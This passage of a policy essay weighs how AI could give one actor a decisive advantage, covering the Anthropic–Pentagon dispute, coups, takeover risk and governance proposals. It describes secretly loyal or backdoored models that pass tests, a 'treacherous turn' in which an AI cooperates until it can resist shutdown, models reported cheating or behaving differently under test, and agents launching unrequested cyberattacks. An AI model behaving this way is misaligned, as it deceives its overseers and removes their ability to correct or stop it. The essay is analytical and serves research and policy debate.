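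Anthropic had little control over the models it had already delivered to the Pentagon. According to Lin's order, it was undisputed that the company could not change a deployed model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked it to do. The limits on use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract or to supply its next model, but the Pentagon could then turn to other suppliers, which Hegseth said had never raised these concerns. If five companies could supply a system and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, there would be a 67% chance that at least one agreed.

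The government could do Anthropic a lot of damage, billions of dollars in lost business by the company's estimate, but the threats did not make Anthropic drop its two restrictions. Officials also kept dealing with the company. On 2 March Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote a memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable" threat. Two days later he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close". According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model that spring.

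All this is weaker evidence about a company with a decisive lead. The Pentagon could threaten to exclude Anthropic because other companies had comparable models. If only one company had superintelligence, the government would need that company much more and have a stronger motive to take it over. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic suggests that officials would at least consider a takeover. The company's leaders might then have to choose between handing over their AI and using it to resist.

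### Small groups

At a hearing in the Anthropic case, one of the judges, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A buyer who cannot tell why a model behaves as it does may also be unable to tell whom it really serves. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this among other dangers, and covers how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy.

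Political or military leaders could gradually replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. They could justify this on the grounds that AI systems might be cheaper and faster and reduce casualties. Once these systems did enough of the work of the army and government, a president could cancel an election without any general's support. A small loyal force might be enough, since plotters have sometimes taken over countries with a few battalions by seizing important buildings and convincing everyone else that resistance was pointless.

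Someone inside an AI company could make its models secretly loyal to a group of plotters. The models would behave normally in tests and everyday use, then act for the plotters when needed. Because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, these models could pass their loyalty on to their successors, including systems that the armed forces later bought.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour. But a date is a simple trigger, and a model secretly loyal to a general would have to recognise the right moment to act in a much more complicated situation.

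Exclusive access to the strongest AI systems would help plotters even if the systems had no special loyalty to them. A laboratory's chief executive might have a million copies of an AI that was expert at hacking, weapons design or political strategy, while everyone else had a model several months older. An official supervising a secret government project could have the same opportunity.

Taking over one country requires less power than dominating the world, so people whose AI could defeat every foreign army could probably overpower their own government first. If their country already led the world in AI, they would inherit its lead.

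Davidson and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- Developers should train AI to refuse to help with a coup, even if the request comes from the company's own leaders.
- Auditors should search for secret loyalties, and good security should prevent anyone from secretly altering a model.
- Companies should reveal what their best systems can do and give several independent groups access to them.
- Governments should set rules for their own use of AI and buy it for critical systems from more than one supplier.

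Auditing has some experimental support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could question the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data, and most customers of closed models have the same limits. The sample was also small, and someone secretly planting an aim would try harder to hide it than a researcher would.

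It is less clear how AI should recognise a coup. Leaders who overthrow a constitution often say they are defending it, and judges may disagree or take months to decide. In the Anthropic dispute, two courts ruled in opposite ways within a month on two closely related orders. A military AI required to obey only lawful orders could not have waited for the courts to agree. Generals may also dislike a weapon that can refuse orders, for the same reason Thayer dislikes a supplier that can refuse.

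Giving more groups access to powerful AI makes it harder for any one of them to take over, but it also gives thieves and terrorists more places to get it. Governments racing to build AI might reject wider access because they fear foreign spies more than a takeover by their own officials.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* raises a different objection, that human takeover attempts could make an AI takeover very easy. Plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily have people supervise it while it did so. If the AI still handed power to the plotters, that would be encouraging evidence that its makers had succeeded in controlling it, though the coup would still have overthrown the government.

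### The AI itself

An AI system built to win a decisive advantage for its owner could take that advantage for itself, because the owner would have to give it the means of winning. Depending on the plan, the system might design weapons, break into computer networks, run factories or command robots. In a race against rivals, people would have little time to check its work, and might not understand it anyway.

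An AI system whose aims differ from its owner's has a reason to cooperate as long as people can retrain it or switch it off, because open disobedience would probably fail. It therefore passes the same tests as a loyal system. It might also help to build its successors and give them its own aims. Once AI runs the armed forces and most of the economy, and the owner has dismissed the people who could have done those jobs instead, the owner has no way to enforce an order. Bostrom calls the change from cooperation to open resistance a "treacherous turn".

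In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers found that models sometimes cheated on tasks, worked around restrictions, or behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test. Training therefore does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want, but these findings do not show that any model has a lasting aim of its own or could take over a country.

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to use an advantage that people would leave unused, partly because people have scruples and fear losses. Members of a human group also have to worry about one another, since those who help a leader conquer the world could be the next victims. And each gain in wealth or power usually benefits people less than the one before, so they will not risk everything to get more.

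Suppose a government controls a quarter of the world's resources. It can gamble them on a 60% chance of controlling everything, losing them all if it fails. If it considers a quarter of the world 90% as good as the whole, it should refuse. An AI whose only goal was to maximise its resources would value the quarter at only 25% of the whole, so it would accept any gamble with a better than 25% chance of success. The AI could also fill its organisation with copies of itself that shared its goal, avoiding much of the mistrust found in a human conspiracy.

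The argument that an AI would try to take over the world is strong for an AI with an unlimited goal, but not every AI will necessarily have one. A system with a limited task might gain nothing from taking over, and one trained to follow rules might obey them even when breaking them would help it. Even an ambitious AI might wait if its position was improving. But if several developers build powerful systems, a single system with an unlimited goal may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a developer trying to win a world-changing race has a reason to build a system that pursues its objectives very persistently.

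### Comparing the three routes

The table below gives rough judgements about each route, assuming that the technology works well enough to bring a decisive advantage.

| Risk | Advanced AI | Limited AI | Another technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | High if rivals see the lead coming and can still attack | High unless other countries agree to inspections | Lower while the project is hidden, very high if two rivals get assemblers together |
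| Tyranny | High, because the holder needs very few people | High, because the holder can watch everyone | Moderate, because the holder still needs soldiers and officials |
| Loss of control | Highest, and probably impossible to reverse | Lower at first, but rises with each upgrade | Low, apart from accidents with self-copying machines |
| Lasting entrenchment | High, because AI could keep a regime's aims unchanged | High while the surveillance works | Lower, because rivals may catch up and rulers die |

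Nanotechnology's main accident risk is that self-copying machines might spread out of control. Drexler warned of this in 1986, but later argued that nobody needs to build machines that could survive in the wild.

AI matters more for entrenchment because dictatorships often become unstable when a ruler dies. If each change of ruler has a 20% chance of ending a regime, the regime has about an 11% chance of surviving ten changes. AI could avoid this problem by enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution could store its aims digitally, keep many copies and use AI to correct errors. They think it might preserve those aims for millions of years or longer if no outside force was strong enough to stop it.

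The limited-AI route could also lead to permanent tyranny by accident, if surveillance meant only to stop dangerous AI gradually expanded to other uses. Samuel Martin calls this "mission creep".

Writers disagree about which of these risks is worst. Samuel Martin considers war the greatest danger from human misuse of AI, rating it moderately plausible and highly severe. He rates a stable world dictatorship as less plausible and somewhat less severe. Martin bases these ratings mostly on intuition and leaves AI takeover out of the comparison. In the 2019 survey of researchers behind the analysis, respondents gave about 40% of the probability to war, misuse and other scenarios, and most of the rest to scenarios in which AI systems end up in control. Their confidence in these answers was low, with a median of 2 out of 7.

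Yudkowsky thinks loss of control is by far the most likely result of building superintelligence. Aschenbrenner also takes that danger seriously, but he especially fears that a dictatorship will win the race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect that a race would raise the risk of war, tyranny and loss of control.

Much of the disagreement about whether tyranny or loss of control is more likely comes down to how hard AI is to control, because a tyrant can use only an AI that obeys. Suppose a quarter of the people who might win a decisive advantage would become tyrants. Tyranny is then more likely than loss of control only if the chance of keeping the AI under control is above 80%. If half of them would become tyrants, the threshold falls to 67%. Someone as pessimistic about control as Yudkowsky will therefore worry much less about who owns the first superintelligence than someone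 who expects its makers to control it.

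## Which policies suit which route?

A government that expects to control its AI has a reason to build it first, while one that doesn't has a reason to stop everyone from building it. Most plans for governing advanced AI follow one of three strategies.

Under *Strategic Advantage*, the United States, perhaps with allies, takes charge of its AI companies, builds a large lead, and uses it to stop others from getting dangerous AI. Supporters have to assume that the developers can control what they build and that the winners will stay accountable.

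Under *Cooperative Development*, companies keep building AI under national laws and international agreements on testing and security. Careful developers stay ahead and spread defensive AI widely, so nobody has to dominate. This takes time and works only if defence can roughly keep up with attack.

In a global moratorium, governments jointly stop development above some level of capability until researchers know how to make it safe. They have to reach an agreement, catch anyone who cheats, and use the time well.

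The choice of strategy depends largely on how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to align, meaning to give it aims that match its developers' intentions. The table shows roughly which strategy looks best in each case, assuming governments could carry out any of them.

| Alignment | Within about 3 years | 3 to 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Advantage or moratorium | Advantage | Cooperation | Cooperation |
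| Moderate | Moratorium | Advantage or moratorium | Cooperation with strict oversight, or advantage | Cooperation |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Moratorium | Perhaps cooperation |

If alignment is very hard, it makes no difference who builds the AI first, because nobody will control it. If it is easy but time is short, the main dangers are misuse and war, and a single well-guarded project might limit the misuse. If there are decades to prepare, ordinary regulation has a chance to work.

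The situations in the left-hand column favour a moratorium, but they also give governments the least time to negotiate one. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the world is already in one of those situations.

Some choices are also easier to reverse than others. Regulators who start with cooperation can tighten the rules until they amount to a halt. A country that has spent years racing will find it harder to convince its rivals that it now wants a treaty. A halt can also be hard to end safely. If only AI research stops and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, developers coming out of a ten-year halt will be able to buy 32 times as much computing power for the same money.

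### Four scenarios from MIRI

In MIRI's 2025 agenda, Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures by their risks. In one, "Off Switch", governments would build the legal and technical means to stop AI development everywhere before deciding whether to use them. Another, "Light-Touch", resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. A third, "Threat of Sabotage", is close to MAIM.

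| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who expect superintelligence to escape control by default. The halt still rates best without the first column, so a reader who thinks alignment is easy could reach the same ranking. The ratings depend more on whether the halt would work. They admit that a halt would be difficult to set up and is not a complete strategy, since somebody eventually has to decide when to restart. If one country secretly broke the halt, the dangers could be the same as those of a national project, with less warning.

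Threat of Sabotage requires security at AI projects to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to see what is happening and interfere. Better security alone could upset this balance.

### The case for seeking a lead

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for a democratic lead in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the offer than fighting a stronger opponent.

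The offer to share medicines and economic growth is an important part of the plan because it might give rivals something to lose. If the coalition only threatened them, they would have a strong reason to attack early. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. But some of that help ended up in weapons programmes. India used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

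Anthropic favours democracies keeping a lead over China in AI. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies are far ahead because they tightened controls on chips, stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, and adopted AI quickly. In the other, they did too little and China is close behind.

By September 2026 Amodei also wanted to slow down, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

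Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do whether or not others follow. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as these can be verified. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws covering much of this, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

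### How much time can a lead buy?

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also says that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. These positions are hard to combine, since the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in early December.

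A slowdown might last longer than the lead if it also slowed China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it would slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to work from. If each month the leader delays also delays the follower by a fraction *d* of a month, the lead shrinks by 1 − *d* months for each month of delay. A lead of *L* months therefore allows a total delay of *L*/(1 − *d*) months.

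| Share of the delay that also falls on the follower | Delay that a three-month lead can buy |
|---|---|
| None | 3 months |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 75% | 12 months |
| 87.5% | 24 months |

The year or two Amodei wants is possible without China's agreement only if at least three-quarters of the delay also falls on China. Nobody has measured this share. *America First*, an essay that makes a similar argument and describes itself as speculative, proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown in public. If the share is small, Amodei's third step matters far more than his second.

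Slowing AI development would set America back much more than ordinary safety rules would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the effect of safety campaigners' concrete demands at perhaps 1 to 2%, which is small compared with America's advantage in computing power. The fear of losing to China is therefore a poor argument against testing models, though a better one against America stopping development alone.

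Critics attacked Amodei's September essay from opposite sides. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that it concedes too much. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". One Chinese commentator pointed out that Amodei wants China's cooperation while asking Washington to cut off China's access to chips. These aims conflict, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while restricting trade with each other.

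Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the leading AI company should help decide how fast all companies may advance. If every company slows by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead. This is a good reason for governments to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are wrong.

### Separating the premises

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay that Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks the argument for an American race into four claims:

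1. An AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible.
2. It would be good for the United States to gain that advantage first.
3. The United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying to build it is still the best choice after other countries react.

People who argue about the fourth claim often take the first three for granted. Someone who is 80% confident in each claim, given the ones before it, should be only 41% confident that all four are true.

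Mateusz has the most doubts about the third. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted. The essay's most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and drive visitors away with arrows. Despite their enormous technological advantage, modern states have not been able to impose their will there by morally acceptable means.

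The island is weak evidence, because India has chosen to protect it and could easily take it. "At an acceptable moral cost" also makes the test stricter than Bostrom's definition. A ruthless government could have a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense and fail this test. But the stricter test is fair for supporters of the entente, because they want democratic values to spread, not just for somebody to win.

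If the third claim is false, the race could end in two ways. The rivals might stay level and settle into another Cold War, with proxy wars and AI connected to nuclear weapons. Or the United States might gain a lead that was useful but not decisive. It could then attack China before China caught up, but it made no such attack on the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s. Mateusz concludes that there is no point in racing for an advantage nobody is willing to use.

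That last step goes too far. A country might want better AI to defend its networks or deter an invasion, even if it never planned to attack. Bauschard, who criticises the language of racing, accepts that democracies need enough capability for this. However, the goal is then to avoid falling far behind, which doesn't require getting far ahead. Pursuing only that goal would also give rivals less reason for a preventive attack.

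Some of the essay's evidence is also dated. It argued in 2025 that complicated cyberattacks would remain hard to automate, but the AI Security Institute's recent results make that less convincing. It also found no sign that China was trying to build an AI capable of world domination, and warned that an American crash programme might provoke such an attempt. China's progress since then shows that its companies want to compete at the frontier, but it is much weaker evidence of whether its government wants to dominate the world.

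Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, objects to the fourth claim. In *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 reply to the entente strategy, he calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes. His argument, like the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, is strongest if AI is hard to control, so people who think alignment is easy can reject it without contradicting themselves.

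Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies used the Chinese threat to argue for lighter regulation, military contracts and other policies they wanted. Their claims may still be true, but a government should seek evidence of China's aims from sources with less to gain.

### If progress is limited or easy to copy

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman avoid relying on one forecast. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they ask whether AI will lead to superintelligence or remain limited and uneven, whether other countries can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to the frontier. Whether a decisive advantage is possible depends mostly on the answers to the first two questions.

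| | Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Breakthroughs are easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| **AI reaches superintelligence** | A lead may be decisive, so security, chip controls and agreements with rivals all matter most | Nobody keeps a lead for long, so joint limits and defences matter more than being first |
| **AI stays limited** | A lead is valuable but ordinary, like a lead in aircraft engines | Countries gain most by using AI widely in factories, services and armies |

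In the bottom row, a crash programme to win superintelligence wastes money and needlessly alarms rivals. In the right-hand column, a government that relies on being first will lose its lead within months. The case for Strategic Advantage has its full force only in the top left corner, where an accident or a preventive war would also be worst.

Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that countries such as India, Japan and South Korea may never catch up if models keep needing huge amounts of computing power and can improve themselves. Otherwise, they could do well by spreading AI through their economies.

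Governments can partly choose which column they are in, because good security makes a breakthrough harder to copy. Chip controls may also make copying harder. The United States restricted chip-making equipment from 2019 and advanced AI chips from 2022, and tightened the rules in each of the next three years. However, CNAS (2025) says smuggling has eroded the American lead. If smuggling is widespread, controls may anger a rival without slowing it much.

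### What can inspectors count?

Any agreement to stop a dangerous technology needs a way to detect cheating. Technologies are easiest to control when they depend on something scarce that inspectors can measure. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. It can compare the plutonium a country declares with what inspectors find.

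Detecting a violation doesn't stop it. In 1992, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium for AI. Suppose a project needs 100,000 chips for three months. A country that hid 10,000 chips and used only those would need about two and a half years to do the same work. Inspectors who missed a tenth of the chips could therefore still delay a violation by more than two years. Hidden chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas plutonium stays usable for thousands of years.

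But a stolen model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. Inspectors therefore have to act before or during training, and they need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

| Technology | What inspectors could count | What would escape them | Policy that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Uranium, plutonium, enrichment plants | Small hidden stocks | Inspections and limits on material |
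| Advanced AI | Chips, data centres, power use | Copied weights and better algorithms | Limits on large training runs, with inspectors on site |
| Limited AI | Fewer chips, if the system is small | Most small systems | Rules on use, and better defences |
| Molecular manufacturing | Nothing scarce until the machines exist | Laboratories that look ordinary | Openness among scientists, and early warning |
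| Code-breaking | Almost nothing | A proof in someone's notebook | Faster replacement of old codes |
| Weapons in space | Rocket launches | The purpose of some satellites | A ban on testing and deployment |

Biological weapons are harder to control because making them requires no scarce input that could be monitored. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the whole class of weapons but set up no inspections, partly because the equipment used to make them also makes vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the convention and still ran a secret weapons programme.

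### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers what would happen if someone invented a weapon that was terrible, cheap and impossible to inspect. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, but Bostrom says this may be luck. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but before anyone knew the physics, nobody could have ruled out making them from sand in a kitchen.

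His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population. The default condition has three features. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all countries to cooperate. And people have such varied motives that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

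Different black balls need different policies. In the "easy nukes" case, any small group can destroy a city. If one person in a million would do it, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Police who stopped 99.99% of them would still have a 55% chance of missing at least one. To cut that chance to 1%, they could fail only about once in 800,000 attempts. This is why Bostrom considers preventive policing on a scale that no country has tried, including a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for signs of forbidden work.

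The "safe first strike" case is closer to a decisive strategic advantage. The danger comes from powerful states, each of which could destroy its rivals by attacking first and fears that they will do the same. Gubrud's rivals with self-copying factories are an example. Policing individuals would not help. Bostrom thinks solving this problem would require global governance strong enough to keep states from attacking one another.

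Bostrom offers these measures for consideration and doesn't say that governments should introduce them now. He recognises that both could lead to tyranny. His argument also depends on people reaching a black ball, and nobody can show in advance that they will.

Policies aimed only at AI have a weakness, because controlling every chip does little to stop a weapon that doesn't need chips. But a system able to stop every possible weapon would come close to being a singleton. For technologies that may be decades away, governments could start with cheaper measures, such as speeding up work on defences and asking scientists to report worrying results early.

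### What governments and companies proposed in late 2026

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026. After the first, in May, Trump said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", as reported in The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). In September the two countries agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

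The American text calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't mean that the talks are about superintelligence. The Chinese version says "AI", as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The United States had tightened its chip controls just beforehand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how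 this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

If both sides kept this promise, a machine could not start a war by itself. But the promise would not close any of the three routes, because a president could still order an attack that AI had planned and made possible. The incident channel could help a government explain that a rogue AI, not its armed forces, was behind a cyberattack.

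People who want more from the talks disagree about how much to ask for. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress wanted the two countries to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the talks as an arms control negotiation, and says that even an agreement on red lines for cyberattacks is too much to expect in the next phase.

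OpenAI's proposal deals more directly with advanced AI. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only when developers can show that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web reports that they would measure ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

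A limit of this kind would slow the advanced-AI route for companies that joined, but wouldn't close it, since the limit is meant to rise. It would also leave the limited-AI route open. A company could run millions of copies of a permitted model, and a system below the limit might still be excellent at cyberattack. If Chinese laboratories didn't join, the limit would face Amodei's problem of how much time the lead provides.

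The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. *Reason* magazine reports that Casar has since made a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban is law. The Act would close the advanced-AI route inside the United States and perhaps part of the limited one, depending on which systems count as precursors. The narrower ban targets a fast takeoff. People could still build superintelligence more slowly, and a country could still try to outgrow its rivals with the AI it already had.

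Neither bill could bind other countries by itself. An American ban might make a treaty easier by showing that Washington was serious, or it might let China take the lead. Which is more likely depends partly on how much Chinese progress relies on American models.

Only the United Nations proposal aims to cover everyone. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Nobody has written the framework yet, so it doesn't block any of the routes. Four days earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. A framework without the United States would leave out the country with most of the world's AI computing power.

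| Proposal | Advanced AI | Limited AI | Another technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement in military decisions | Open | Open, except for machines that decide alone | Open |
| Agreed limits on capability | Slower for those who join | Open below the limit | Open |
| US ban on superintelligence | Closed in the US only | Perhaps partly closed in the US | Open |
| US ban on self-improving AI | Fast takeoff closed in the US, slower progress open | Mostly open | Open |
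| UN framework | Depends on the text and who signs | Depends on the text and who signs | Open, if it covers only AI |

None of these proposals directly restricts nanotechnology or any other non-AI route. A halt to advanced AI would still delay some of those technologies, giving governments longer to decide what to do about an assembler before anyone could build one.
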